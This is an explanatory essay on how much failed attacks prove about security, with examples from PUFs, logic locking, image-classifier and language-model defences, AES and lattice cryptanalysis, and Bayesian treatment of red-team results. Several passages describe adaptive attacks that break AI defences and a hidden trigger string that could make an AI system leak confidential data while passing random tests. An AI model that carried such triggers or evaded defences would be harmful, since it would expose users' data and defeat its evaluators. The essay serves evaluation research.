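The first successful attack often worked only on small versions of a design. In 2010, researchers could model XOR arbiter PUFs with up to five chains, and by 2015 they could model up to nine. An eight-chain PUF designed in 2011 would therefore have resisted the attacks of the time but been vulnerable four years later. The time between a claim of resistance and a successful attack also depends on how much attention the design receives, since a weak design can remain unbroken for years if nobody attacks it.

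### Logic locking

Logic locking protects a chip's design from the factory that makes it by adding gates that need a secret key, which the factory never receives. Early learning-based attacks recovered much of the key from traces that these gates left in the circuit's structure.

*Deceptive Logic Locking for Hardware Integrity Protection against Machine Learning Attacks* (Sisejkovic, Merchant and colleagues, 2021) introduced D-MUX, a scheme designed to remove these traces. Each key bit controls a switch that passes on the signal from one of two wires. D-MUX places the switches so that either wire is equally likely to be the real one, so a learner should predict the key no better than chance. The researchers described D-MUX as the first scheme to withstand all known learning-based attacks.

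About five months later, Alrahis, Patnaik and colleagues (2021) published an attack on D-MUX in *MuxLink*. D-MUX changes the circuit only locally, and the rest still reflects how its designer tends to connect gates. The researchers trained a neural network on the visible connections and used it to judge which of the two wires at each switch was more likely to belong there. On standard test circuits, the attack predicted up to 100% of the key bits correctly. Earlier machine-learning attacks had looked for the key in the switches and their immediate surroundings, so their chance-level scores didn't show that the circuit as a whole revealed nothing about the key.

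### Defences for image classifiers

The clearest figures come from research on adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to make a classifier go wrong. Researchers distinguish standard attacks from adaptive attacks, which they design for the specific defence being tested. An adaptive attacker studies how the defence works, finds out why the standard attack fails, and changes the attack accordingly.

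In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from a single conference. All nine were claimed to resist attackers with full knowledge of the classifier, but none came with a mathematical guarantee. Seven made gradients useless to the attacker, for example by adding a step with no gradient or by changing the image at random. Adversarial examples still existed for these seven, but the usual way of finding them no longer worked. New attacks broke six of them completely and one partially before the conference took place. The other two defences trained the classifier on adversarial examples, and the attacks did not refute the claims made for them.

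Two years later, designers knew they were supposed to use adaptive attacks, and many tried. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) studied 13 recent defences from leading conferences whose designers had tried such attacks, and broke all 13. A designer who has just built a defence may find it hard to look for its weaknesses, and may stop once the first few adaptive attacks fail. The simple sanity checks discussed earlier can catch some of these flawed evaluations.

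Defences for language models have a similar record. In 2025, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues re-evaluated 12 of them in *The Attacker Moves Second* and found that most failed against stronger adaptive attacks, although the original papers had reported almost no successful attacks for the majority.

### What the published record leaves out

These cases don't show that nearly every claim of resistance is false, because researchers can usually publish a successful attack on a well-known design but rarely an unsuccessful one. Suppose designers propose 100 PUFs, and attackers study 20 of them, break 18 and never report the two failures. The literature will then contain 18 attacks, all successful, but the share of weak designs among the 100 could be anything from 18% to 100%.

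Attackers' choice of designs can bias the estimate in either direction. They may choose designs that look easy to break, in which case the typical design is stronger than the record suggests. They may also choose the most prominent designs, which had more careful designers, and ignore weaker ones. The average time from claim to refutation in a table of broken designs is shorter than the average time a new design will survive, because the table leaves out designs that have lasted.

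Athalye and colleagues partly avoided this problem by choosing a group of defences before they knew which would fail, so their result, seven out of nine, has a proper denominator. But the sample is only nine defences from one conference in one year, and it is little evidence about PUFs or ciphers. Nobody has a comparable count of all the PUFs that designers have called secure that includes how much effort attackers spent on each.

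Careful researchers in several fields have repeatedly made this mistake. Often, their tests covered known attacks, and the next successful attack used something those attacks had not.

### When years of failure are good evidence

Cryptographers have no proof that AES is secure either, yet much of the world relies on it. Their confidence comes largely from failed attacks on its mathematics, which are separate from side-channel attacks on the chips that run it. NIST, the US standards institute, adopted AES in 2001. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), AES has received more scrutiny than almost any other encryption algorithm.

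Failed attacks on AES differ from the failures of five standard learners on a new PUF. The design of AES is public, so attackers can use everything except the key. They have tried many different methods over 25 years, and anyone who broke it would become famous. The 128-bit version of AES encrypts a message by repeating an operation, called a round, ten times, and cryptographers regularly publish attacks on versions with fewer rounds. These weaker versions serve as positive controls and show roughly how much stronger the methods would have to become to threaten the full cipher.

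In July 2026, Anthropic reported that its AI model Claude Mythos Preview had made an attack on a seven-round version of the cipher 200 to 800 times as fast. The full cipher remains unbroken, and even the seven-round attack is still far from practical. The attacker would have to get 2¹⁰⁵ messages of their choice encrypted, which would take more than a quadrillion years at a billion messages per second.

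Mythos made much more progress against less-studied systems. HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, had survived two years of expert review in a NIST competition. In 60 hours of work, Mythos developed an attack that cut the estimated number of operations needed to break the smallest version from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions are still impractical to break, but would need keys twice as long to keep their intended security. For the cipher LEA, the best published attack on 13 of its 24 rounds needed 2⁹⁸ pairs of messages, while the new attack needs fewer than 2³⁰ messages and runs in under an hour on a desktop computer.

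One would expect this if long scrutiny removes the easier attacks. But three systems are a small sample, and Anthropic chose to report these results because the attacks had worked. Experts also missed a serious weakness in HAWK during a couple of years of review, and SIKE, another candidate in NIST's competitions, turned out to be breakable on a laptop in an hour.

A cipher's reputation for strength can also discourage people from looking for attacks. Mythos at first produced little against AES and reported that there was "nothing easy to find". A researcher told it that models tend to assume the task is impossible and so don't try, and a few days later it found the key idea for the seven-round attack. If human cryptographers make the same assumption, they may have tried less hard to break a cipher in some later years than in earlier ones.

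### The lattice results of November 2026

The lattice attack mentioned earlier is a harder test of this kind of evidence. Lattice cryptography hides secrets in high-dimensional grids. Two of NIST's standards for resisting quantum computers, ML-KEM for exchanging keys and ML-DSA for signatures, use grids with extra algebraic structure, which makes them more efficient. Ryan (2026) explains in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that the most practical attacks do not use this structure and treat such lattices as if they were as hard to break as generic ones.

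Anthropic found a quantum algorithm that uses the structure. For certain lattice problems, its running time is quasi-polynomial, which means that it grows faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than an exponential. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) gives the running time, for a fixed number of structured components, as roughly

n^O(log n)

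where n is the size of each component. CIRG, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, is a new panel of 21 experts, according to Newsroom America's *Anthropic Reports Advance in Lattice Cryptography, Says Current Security Systems Unaffected* (2026).

The panel concluded that the attack is far from breaking ML-KEM or ML-DSA. Both standards use components of size 256, and at that size the new algorithm is vastly slower than the best older attacks, which are themselves far from practical. The new algorithm would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations to break even the smallest versions.

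An attack can be better in theory but worse in practice. Suppose an old attack takes 2ⁿ steps and a new one takes n to the power 20 log₂ n. At n = 256, the old attack takes 2²⁵⁶ steps and the new one 2¹²⁸⁰. At n = 4,096, the old one takes 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ and the new one only 2²⁸⁸⁰. The new attack is faster for large n, but it doesn't make someone who uses n = 256 any less safe. ML-KEM and ML-DSA also reach higher security levels by adding components instead of enlarging them, and the new attack takes more steps as the number of components grows.

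Years of failed attacks had supported the belief that nobody can break the standards at their present sizes, and this still holds after the new result. They had also supported the belief that the standards' security against quantum computers would grow rapidly with the size of the components, which was wrong for this kind of lattice. The panel expects further improvements to the attack soon, but doesn't know whether these will reduce the computation needed to break the standards. It recommends continuing to adopt the standards because the older systems they replace are much easier for a quantum computer to break. It also recommends combining them with schemes based on different mathematics. Ryan sees no reason for current users to change anything yet. Newsroom America reports that Anthropic has less long-term confidence in structured lattices than before, but still considers both standards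 among the strongest available.

There had been some warning of this result. In June 2026, the cr.yp.to blog (2026) argued that earlier attacks had weakened ideal lattices, the simplest structured kind, so much that no expert would recommend them as a foundation for security. A prominent security proof from 2012 had assumed that problems on these lattices were hard. The blog's claim about every expert is a strong one, but partial attacks of this sort are useful evidence even when the deployed system remains unbroken.

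Anthropic also reported failing to find a better quantum attack on unstructured lattices, or a better attack for ordinary computers on mainstream lattice systems of either kind. The panel counts the result for unstructured lattices, together with new theoretical support from the same research, as meaningful evidence that those systems can resist quantum computers. It asks AI companies to publish what they tried, which systems resisted, and how much effort they spent on each. With that information, cryptographers could distinguish a system that survived a serious attack from one that hardly anyone had examined.

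## How much weight to give a failed attack, and how to report it

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability given new evidence, shows how much a failed attack should lower the estimated probability that a system is weak.

### Bayes' rule for a failed attack

Let w be the probability, before the test, that a design is weak. Let d be the test's detection rate, the share of weak designs it would break. If the test never breaks a secure design, the probability that a design is weak after the test has failed to break it is

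P(weak after failure) = w(1 − d) / [w(1 − d) + (1 − w)]

Suppose attackers could learn 80 out of every 100 new PUF designs, and a test attack breaks 40% of those. It breaks 32 designs and fails on the other 48, as well as on the 20 secure ones. Of the 68 designs that survive, 48 are learnable, or about 71%. A failed attack therefore lowers the estimated probability that a design is learnable only from 80% to 71%. If the attack instead broke 95% of the learnable designs, it would miss four, and only four of the 24 survivors would be learnable, or about 17%.

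The 80% is an assumption, and the table shows how the answer depends on it.

| Probability of weakness before the test | After failure, test detects 40% | After failure, test detects 95% | After failure, test detects 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 13% | 1% | 0.2% |
| 50% | 38% | 5% | 1% |
| 80% | 71% | 17% | 4% |
| 95% | 92% | 49% | 16% |

A failed attack multiplies the odds of weakness by 1 − d, whatever those odds were, so people who disagree about the starting probability can still agree on this factor. In the example, a test with d = 40% reduces odds of 4 to 1 to 2.4 to 1, and a test with d = 95% reduces them to 1 to 5.

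Usually the detection rate is uncertain too. If it is equally likely to be 40% or 95%, the estimate is 57% rather than 44%, the midpoint between 71% and 17%. It is higher because a poor test fails more often than a good one, so a failure is also evidence that the test was poor. An evaluator who isn't sure whether a test works should therefore put the estimate closer to the pessimistic figure.

In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) applies the same reasoning to red-teaming, in which testers try to make an AI system misbehave. Kaur points out that evaluators need a positive control to estimate the detection rate, and that almost no AI laboratory reports the result of one. For PUFs, a detection rate measured on old designs is probably too high for a new one, because researchers developed the attacks on those designs. The detection rate also depends on the evaluator's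 budget. Rezaeezade notes that small changes to a neural network's settings or starting conditions can decide whether a side-channel attack succeeds, so an evaluator who tries two settings has a lower detection rate than one who tries 200.

The formula assumes that the test never breaks a secure design, but a careless definition of success can violate this. For example, an evaluator who counts any score significantly above 50% as a break will wrongly reject some secure but biased PUFs. Kaur's version of the formula allows for such cases by multiplying the odds by

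(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀)

where q₁ is the attack's success rate on weak systems and q₀ its success rate on secure ones. With rates of 90% and 10%, one failure divides the odds of weakness by nine. With rates of 90% and 85%, even five independent failures divide them by less than eight. An attack's success rate on weak systems is therefore not enough to show how much its failure means.

How much evidence is enough depends on how much harm each mistake would do. Suppose that selling a weak device would do ten times as much harm as delaying a secure one. The designer should then sell only if the odds of weakness are below 1 to 10. If the odds were 4 to 1 before the test, the test must be able to detect at least 97.5% of weak designs. If the two mistakes were equally harmful, 75% would be enough.

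### Why five learners are not five tests

Researchers often run several learners to make a failure more convincing. Suppose each of five learners misses 60% of weak designs. If their failures are independent, all five miss a weak design with probability 0.6⁵, or about 8%. In the illustrative example, five failures would then reduce the probability of weakness from 80% to 24%. But if the learners always fail on the same designs, the five together still miss 60% of weak designs, and the probability falls only to 71%, the same as with one learner.

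Real panels fall in between. Suppose half of all weak designs have a pattern that none of the five learners can find, such as a parity, and that each learner independently misses 20% of the other half. Each still misses 60% overall. Together they miss almost exactly half of all weak designs, because at least one of them nearly always finds the pattern in the other half. Five failures then leave a 67% probability of weakness, and a hundred more learners of the same kind would not reduce it further. A single learner based on linear algebra would reduce it to 50% if it could find half of the patterns that the five cannot.

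The five learners in the resistor-capacitor study used the same 56,000 training examples, the same raw challenge bits and presumably much of the same code. Too little data, an unhelpful input representation or an indexing error would make all five fail. The researchers could have made the failures more independent by varying the data, input representation and code as well as the learner.

Repeating the same attack helps rule out bad luck. *Still Making Noise* (Kim, Picek and colleagues, 2025) reviews an earlier side-channel study that divided its measurements into training and test sets in several ways, and some divisions gave radically different results from others. A failure on one division may therefore be bad luck, and repeating the attack on other divisions would show this. But if the learner can't represent the pattern, it will fail on every division.

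### No failures in 520 trials

Some tests consist of many separate trials, and the result is the number of trials in which something went wrong. If the probability of a failure is p in each of n independent trials, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. Hanley and Lippman-Hand published this "rule of three" in 1983 for researchers who had observed no events.

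Kaur applies it to AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests that testers use to check whether a language model refuses. If a model gives no harmful answers in 520 trials, the upper bound on its rate of harmful answers is 0.57%. This is a useful result, but a model at the bound would still give about 5,700 harmful answers per million requests of this kind.

The table gives Kaur's figures for several true rates. The last column shows how many trials without a harmful answer it takes to make the stated rate ten times less likely relative to a rate half as high.

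| True rate of harmful answers | Chance that 520 trials show none | Trials needed to bring that chance below 5% | Trials for a tenfold change in the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 299 | 458 |
| 0.1% | 59.4% | 2,995 | 4,602 |
| 0.01% | 94.9% | 29,956 | 46,049 |
| 0.001% | 99.5% | 299,572 | 460,514 |

With 520 trials, a clean result is strong evidence against a rate of 1% but almost no evidence against a rate of 0.01%. Kaur concludes that no benchmark of feasible size can provide the evidence needed for very rare harms, and that developers need another kind of evidence.

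Seeing no harmful answers can even be more informative than seeing one. Suppose the rate of harmful answers is either 1% or 0.5%. In 520 trials, the higher rate would produce about five harmful answers and the lower one between two and three. Seeing none strongly favours the lower rate, and seeing one favours it less strongly. Kaur calculates that with 520 trials, a single harmful answer is more informative than none only when the higher rate is below about 0.13%.

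All these figures require independent trials, but benchmark writers often produce many related prompts from one template. If each template has 25 prompts and the correlation between their outcomes is 0.1, 520 prompts are equivalent to only about 153 independent ones under Kaur's approximation. The upper bound then rises to about 2%.

Evaluators also have to say what they counted. According to Kaur, Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 reports that four of 328 prompts led to an answer more harmful than a standard refusal. This gives a range of 0.3% to 3.1% for the share of such prompts. But the testers sampled five answers to each prompt, and the card doesn't give the number of harmful answers among all 1,640, so readers can't calculate how often a user would receive one.

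The problem is greatest when a person adapts the attack in response to the system's replies. If an expert bases each of 100 prompts on the reply to the previous one, the prompts aren't independent, and Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial. By the exact formula, one failed campaign gives an upper bound of 95% on the success rate of such campaigns, which is almost uninformative. Five failed campaigns by different people lower the bound to 45%, and it takes 59 to reach 5%.

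Expert campaigns can still be worth the effort. Bayes' rule accounts for the attacker's skill through the detection rate, which the rule of three leaves out. If experts break 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, a single failed campaign is as informative as about 4,400 benchmark prompts without a failure, assuming unsafe models fail on 0.1% of prompts and safe ones on 0.05%. However, the evaluator has to know how often experts break each kind of model, which requires running campaigns on both.

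The same distinction applies to PUFs. In the resistor-capacitor study, 256,000 predicted bits are enough to measure each model's accuracy precisely, but the five learners provide at most five tests of whether anyone can model the circuit.

### Attackers choose their inputs

The rule of three bounds the failure rate on inputs like those in the test, but an attacker can use other inputs. Suppose an AI system reveals confidential data whenever a request contains a particular string of ten characters. Random test requests will almost never contain that string, so the system could pass a billion trials, giving an upper bound on its failure rate of three in a billion. Someone who discovered the string could make the system fail every time.

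Kaur makes a general version of this argument. Inputs that cause failures can be arbitrarily rare in the test and still make up almost everything the system later receives. Without an assumption linking the test inputs to those later inputs, a test with no failures puts no upper limit on how often the system will fail in use, and more trials of the same kind don't help.

To see how well benchmarks resemble real use, Kaur compared two benchmarks of harmful requests with 9,089 questions from real chatbot users. On a measure of shared vocabulary, the benchmark requests were about three times as similar to each other as to the real questions. But most of the real questions came from ordinary users, so Kaur notes that the benchmarks could still resemble real attacks. Kaur knows of no large public collection of attacks to compare them with.

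Even an attacker who chooses inputs at random may benefit from making many attempts. If the system's true failure rate were 0.57% per attempt, someone who could make 500 independent attempts would succeed at least once about 94% of the time. A bound on the rate per attempt is therefore only reassuring if the system also limits the number of attempts.

PUF experiments that test a model only on random challenges have the same limitation if an attacker can influence which challenge the verifier sends. A better test would let the attacker search for challenges with predictable responses, then measure the model's accuracy on new challenges of that kind.

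### Can any observation count in favour of security?

Cormac Herley, a security researcher at Microsoft, argued in *Unfalsifiability of Security Claims* (2016) that observation can show that a system is insecure but not that it is secure. One successful attack refutes the claim that a set of protections is sufficient. But no observation can refute the claim that a protection is necessary, because that would require showing that a system without it is secure.

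Take the claim that an XOR arbiter PUF needs at least 12 chains to be secure. If a ten-chain version survives every attack for ten years, a supporter can still reply that the right attack hasn't appeared yet. But a single successful attack on a 12-chain version would refute the claim that 12 chains are enough. Herley concluded that security advice tends to accumulate. New attacks give people reasons to add protections, but nothing can conclusively justify removing one, so mistakes persist and people have no good way to decide which protections matter most.

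One reply is that evidence doesn't have to be conclusive to be useful. In the example at the start of this section, the attack had a 95% chance of succeeding if the design was weak. Its failure didn't prove the design secure, but it reduced the probability of weakness from 80% to 17%, which should be enough to change many decisions. The remaining 17% does leave the design's security uncertain, but most empirical claims would also fail a standard of certainty.

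Another reply is to make the claim narrower. For example, an experiment can support or refute the claim that Gavra's network models this PUF from 100,000 CRPs in at most one run out of 20. Similarly, an organisation could compare how often attackers break into accounts with and without some protection. Equal rates in a large enough comparison would be a good reason to drop the protection, although they wouldn't prove that the accounts were secure.

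Neither reply fully answers Herley. The narrower claims are testable because they leave out the unknown attacks that worry people most, and a Bayesian estimate depends on a detection rate that nobody can measure for such attacks. His argument is strongest against broad statements such as "resistant to machine learning", made without specifying an attacker or a limit on effort.

### Tying a test to the effort of an attack

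Certification under the Common Criteria avoids some of this difficulty by limiting the claim to attacks that require less than a certain level of effort and resources. Evaluators rate an attack by the time, expertise, equipment, knowledge of the product and access to it that the attacker needs. They assign points for each factor, and the total places the attack on a scale of attack potential from basic to high. If the evaluators find a workable attack within the level claimed for the product, the product fails. An attack above that level remains a known risk but doesn't prevent certification.

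For smartcards, evaluators rate the effort of finding an attack separately from the effort of repeating it. This distinction matters for machine-learning attacks, because an expert may need months to develop a model that others can then use in minutes. According to *Fault Attacks on Secure Embedded Software* (2020), vendors, certification bodies and laboratories maintain the rating procedure together, and the aim is for a product to remain secure for several years. Rezaeezade adds that these groups keep their list of known attacks confidential.

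A passed test therefore supports a claim of the form "the evaluators found no attack that requires fewer resources than this". Buyers often think it means more. Patel explains that in many evaluations, the evaluators search for published weaknesses and try to exploit them, assuming an attacker with basic potential, who has little time, standard equipment and public knowledge. The certificate covers one version of a product in one configuration and is not a claim that the product has no vulnerabilities.

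Products with higher ratings have also had serious flaws. Researchers found one, called ROCA, in chips that had received certificates at high assurance levels. To attack another certified product, a device for entering PINs, attackers only had to make a small hole in the case and attach a paperclip to an internal wire. This attack would have had a very low rating, but nobody had thought of it. A rating system can measure the effort required only for attacks that evaluators consider. Patel also notes that the vendor chooses and pays the laboratory, so the laboratory has little commercial reason to look harder.

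Attacks get easier as tools and knowledge spread, so a passed test becomes weaker evidence over time. The certification rules of Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) account for this. Its *Notes on Application and Interpretation (AIS)* include a document on how the validity of tests on smartcard chips depends on when the evaluators ran them.

Researchers can also look for the point at which an attack stops working. Rezaeezade describes an approach that begins with the most capable attacker imaginable, who succeeds, and then gradually removes the attacker's advantages. *Profiled Side-channel Analysis in the Efficient Attacker Framework* likewise examines how little power an attacker needs to succeed. A report that an attack works with 50,000 measurements and fails with 20,000 is more useful than a report of failure alone, because it shows that the attack can work and gives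 readers a limit to compare with the number of measurements a real attacker could collect.

### What BSI expects of machine-learning attacks

BSI has a separate guideline, dated February 2024, for evaluating resistance to side-channel attacks that use machine learning. Rezaeezade says it sets out the requirements for such attacks, and Kim and colleagues report that it is mostly about deep learning. According to BSI's *Side-Channel Resistance*, it belongs to AIS 46, the part of the German certification rules that deals with cryptography. BSI intends it as a basis for evaluations, so a laboratory working under these rules will have to consider machine-learning attacks.

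A serious attempt would draw on the strongest attack methods, which BSI considers it fundamentally important for evaluators to know. BSI's *Applications of Artificial Intelligence in Cryptography* adds that machine learning generally works best when combined with expert knowledge of where a device might leak information. A generic network that fails on unfamiliar measurements would be a weak test by this standard, as the experiment with the decoy key also showed.

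In a 2018 competition to recover an AES key from power measurements, a BSI team won two categories by combining a neural network with a SAT solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of logical conditions. The network extracted information from the measurements, and the solver could use the known structure of AES to find a key that fitted that information. An evaluator who looked only at the network's predictions might have underestimated the whole attack.

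Kim and colleagues point out that evaluators often can't find out why a deep-learning attack failed. In *It's Not Just a Phase*, Karayalçin, Krček and Picek (2025) developed a way to identify the leaks that a successful network exploits, but they note that such methods offer little insight when the network's best guess at the key is wrong. Their experiments also show why evaluators should report how long they trained. On one protected device, a network made no progress for about 15 passes through the data, improved until about the 40th, and improved again between the 70th and 85th.

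### What a report should contain

Kaur proposes a template for reporting a test that found nothing. The template includes the threat model, the type of attack, the exact number of independent trials and what counts as one, the upper bound, and the attack's success rates on systems known to be weak and known to be safe. Readers can use these to calculate how far the result should change their estimate. Developers could fill in much of the template from data they already have, but in nine public documents from AI developers, Kaur found only one harm rate reported with exact counts of both failures and trials.

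*Practice Makes (Im)Perfect* (2026) proposes similar standards for side-channel attacks on processors. It recommends that researchers name the exact processor model, publish their code and other materials, give the number of samples and state what each attack requires. It considers naming only a processor family a flaw if processors in that family behave differently. These details matter at least as much for a failed attack, because others need them to judge how good the attempt was.

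A report should show the trend as well as the final score. Kim and colleagues describe an attack on a masked version of AES that didn't recover the key with the available measurements. But the correct key rose steadily in the ranking as they used more measurements, so they concluded that an attacker with enough measurements could break the device. If they had reported only the final ranking, the experiment would have looked like a failure.

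The table applies these points to the resistor-capacitor study.

| What to report | Resistor-capacitor study |
|---|---|
| Attacker's information | Challenges and responses only |
| Training data | 56,000 CRPs |
| Learners | Two based on neural networks and three on decision trees, all using raw challenge bits |
| Baseline | About 55%, from always answering 1; the study used 50% |
| Result on new challenges | 50.06–53.27% of bits correct; no complete response correct |
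| Trend with more data | Not reported |
| Detection rate on weak PUFs | Not measured |
| Reliability of the responses | Not measured for this version |

Without a detection rate, readers can't use Bayes' rule to put a number on the study's evidence. Acharya and colleagues concluded that their PUF strongly resists modelling attacks. Their evidence supports a conclusion more like this:

> Five standard learners, trained on the raw bits of 56,000 challenge-response pairs, predicted between 50.06% and 53.27% of response bits for new challenges. None did better than always answering 1, which would be right about 55% of the time, and none predicted a complete 32-bit response. One network did better than its tendency to answer 1 would explain, so it may have found a weak pattern. The experiment did not include a PUF with a known weakness, so it is unclear how likely these learners were to find a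 weakness in this circuit. The results do not cover attackers who use other learners, collect more data, know the circuit's equations, choose their own challenges or take physical measurements.

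## What can support a security claim better

Some arguments for a system's security rest on assumptions about a mathematical problem or about the device, rather than on a list of learning algorithms that failed to break the system. A real device may not satisfy those assumptions.

### Making prediction as hard as a known problem

A reduction is a proof that anyone who could break a system could also solve a problem that researchers believe is hard. Blum and Micali used one for their generator. *Trapdoor Computational Fuzzy Extractors and Stateless Cryptographically-Secure Physical Unclonable Functions* (Herder, Ren and colleagues, 2017) gives one for a PUF. The hard problem in that case is learning parity with noise (LPN), which means finding a secret subset from parities that are sometimes wrong.

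The device contains several hundred pairs of ring oscillators, which are loops of logic gates whose speed varies with manufacturing. Each pair supplies one bit, depending on which oscillator is faster, and together these bits form a list e. To create a challenge, the device picks a random 128-bit secret s and computes

b = A · s + e (mod 2)

where A is a fixed public table of random bits. Each row of A selects some bits of s, and the device adds their parity to the bit from one oscillator pair. The challenge is b, along with a check value that lets the device reject altered challenges. The response is a hash of s, a scrambled value from which nobody can feasibly recover s.

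When the device receives this challenge later, it measures its oscillators again. Some pairs may give a different bit, but the device can see how large each speed difference is, so it uses only the pairs with a large difference. It subtracts their bits from b and solves the remaining equations for s by Gaussian elimination. An outsider knows A and b but not the oscillator bits e, so to them those bits are noise that makes nearly half of the equations wrong.

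The proof supposes that an attacker can produce a valid new challenge with its response. Someone who wants to solve an LPN problem could then give it to the attacker as a challenge from a real device. They could also make more challenges by adding A · d to b for random strings d, which changes the secret to s + d and leaves the noise unchanged. The proof treats the hash as ideal, so the attacker can't know the hash of a secret without computing it. Anyone who watches those computations can read off the secret, work out the noise and solve the original problem. So if LPN is hard, no efficient attacker can succeed, whatever learning algorithm they use.

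Small changes to the design would invalidate this argument. If the device used a different table each time, an attacker could add two sets of equations to cancel the oscillator bits, leaving equations without noise. Noise alone doesn't make a problem hard. *Polynomial Bounds for Learning Noisy Optical Physical Unclonable Functions* (2023) proves that linear regression can efficiently learn a noisy optical PUF, under mild assumptions about the noise. Regression averages such noise out, but averaging doesn't work for parities, because arithmetic modulo 2 keeps only whether a sum is odd or even.

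### Where a reduction can fail

The theorem shows how the difficulty grows with the length of the secret, but not how long an attack on a 128-bit secret would take. Herder and colleagues had to compare known LPN algorithms to estimate that, and they estimated that three leading ones would do no better than trying all 2¹²⁸ secrets. The argument therefore still depends on a list of attacks, but they target a problem that many researchers have studied for years.

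The proof also assumes that the reliability of each oscillator pair is independent of the bit it gives, which Herder and colleagues call a strong assumption. They offer a modified design that doesn't need this assumption, but its proof relies on a new conjecture about a variant of LPN. They also point out that no measurements can prove that a device's bits are independent.

In *FPGA Implementation of a Cryptographically-Secure PUF Based on Learning Parity with Noise* (2017), Jin, Herder and colleagues built a simplified version with 450 oscillator pairs on a reprogrammable chip. It reproduced its responses in 1,000 measurements at temperatures between 0 and 70 °C. The design saves space by having an untrusted processor do the Gaussian elimination, so the device has to reveal which pairs are reliable. The proof therefore assumes that LPN remains hard for someone who knows this. Jin and colleagues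 consider the assumption mild, because position affects neighbouring oscillators in almost the same way, and comparing them removes most of the correlation. They warn that replacing the 450 pairs with a smaller circuit would probably violate it. Their version has no protection against side-channel attacks, which the proof doesn't cover.

Researchers can sometimes close such gaps. *Learning Parity with Physical Noise* (Bellizia, 2021) studies circuits that produce LPN's errors physically, and finds that the error rate can depend on the data. In the standard problem it doesn't, but the paper proves that the altered problem is just as hard.

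The security claim for another design rests mainly on Kearns and Valiant's argument that nobody can efficiently learn to decrypt a secure public-key system from examples. In *Lattice PUF*, Wang, Xi and Orshansky (2019) built a PUF whose challenges are encrypted bits and whose responses are the decrypted bits. They also attacked it with several learners, including deep neural networks, which still got almost half the responses wrong after training on up to a million CRPs. As a positive control, a network of the same design got less than 2% wrong on a four-chain XOR arbiter PUF.

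The theorem covers only eavesdroppers. An attacker who could choose challenges freely could obtain noise-free equations for the key, so Wang and colleagues added a counter that limits this choice. They also shortened the challenge from 1,288 bits to 264 by letting the device generate most of it from a short seed. They argue that the shortened version resists the standard attacks on lattice problems, which is weaker support than the original theorem.

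A reduction is also only as good as its assumption. Wang and colleagues note that the interpose PUF's designers had a reduction too, but it assumed that XOR arbiter PUFs were hard to learn. Lattice problems have a much longer record, though the quantum algorithm of November 2026 shows that beliefs about them can change. That algorithm applies to structured lattices, but the lattice PUF is based on an unstructured problem. CIRG recommends designing systems so that owners can quickly replace a weakened scheme, which is difficult when the scheme is built into a chip.

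A paper can also prove something about a PUF without proving that it is secure. *Why Attackers Lose* (Wisiol, Graebnitz and colleagues, 2017) proves that designers can combine any number of chains and still get stable responses for almost all challenges, if a majority vote over repeated runs decides each chain's output. Its security claim, however, rests on how two known attacks scale with the number of chains.

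### Counting the devices that fit the data

Reductions limit what an attacker can compute, whereas the framework Fei and colleagues propose limits what even an attacker with unlimited computing power can infer from the data. In their unpredictability game, the attacker receives N challenge-response pairs and a new random challenge, and has to predict the response. The attacker's advantage is the difference between the probability of a correct prediction and 1/2.

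To calculate it, one considers every device the factory might have produced and keeps those that would have given the N observed responses. If 60% of these answer 1 to the new challenge, the best prediction is 1, and it is right 60% of the time. The data can't distinguish between the remaining devices, so no learner can do better. With responses written as +1 and −1,

advantage = ½ × |average response of the remaining devices|

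For a three-stage arbiter PUF with three known responses, Fei and colleagues calculate an accuracy of 72% on a particular fourth challenge, which is an advantage of 0.22.

There is no general formula for larger N, so they simulate a million devices with random delays. They group the devices that give identical responses to the N known challenges, discard groups with only one member, and measure how strongly the members of each remaining group agree on 1,000 new challenges.

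After one known CRP, the reported average responses were about 0.1 to 0.2 away from zero for a 64-stage arbiter PUF, and 0.02 to 0.04 for a feed-forward PUF. An average of 0.1 means that 55% of the remaining devices give the same response. XOR arbiter PUFs were less predictable than single arbiter PUFs, but adding chains beyond five made little difference. The advantage generally grew with N for all the designs.

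They also tested the configurable tristate PUF, which works as an arbiter, bistable-ring or ring-oscillator PUF depending on the challenge. They knew of no successful attack on it, but they concluded that it isn't secure because knowing one challenge-response pair made other responses slightly predictable.

### Are these numbers bounds?

If calculated exactly, the advantage is an upper limit for every attacker in the game, so a small value for a realistic N would be a strong guarantee. But a large value doesn't mean that anyone can carry out an attack. Suppose a device has a random 128-bit AES key, encrypts each challenge with it, and outputs one bit of the result. After 200 CRPs, almost certainly only one key fits the data, so an attacker with unlimited computing power could predict every response. This device would get the worst possible score under the framework, although nobody knows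 a practical way to find the key.

The conclusion about the configurable tristate PUF therefore doesn't follow. A small bias after one CRP is harmless in many authentication schemes, and it doesn't show that an attacker could feasibly exploit a larger set of CRPs.

The simulation can also overstate predictability because small groups agree by chance. Two devices with unrelated responses give the same answer to half of all challenges. Their average response is +1 or −1 for those challenges and 0 for the rest, so its average distance from zero is 0.5. This looks like an advantage of 0.25, or 75% accuracy, even if the devices are unpredictable. The table shows what the method would report for a million such devices, whose true predictability is 50%.

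| Known CRPs | Typical group size | Apparent accuracy of the best attacker |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500,000 | 50.1% |
| 10 | 1,000 | 51% |
| 15 | 30 | 57% |
| 20 | 2 or 3 | 75% |

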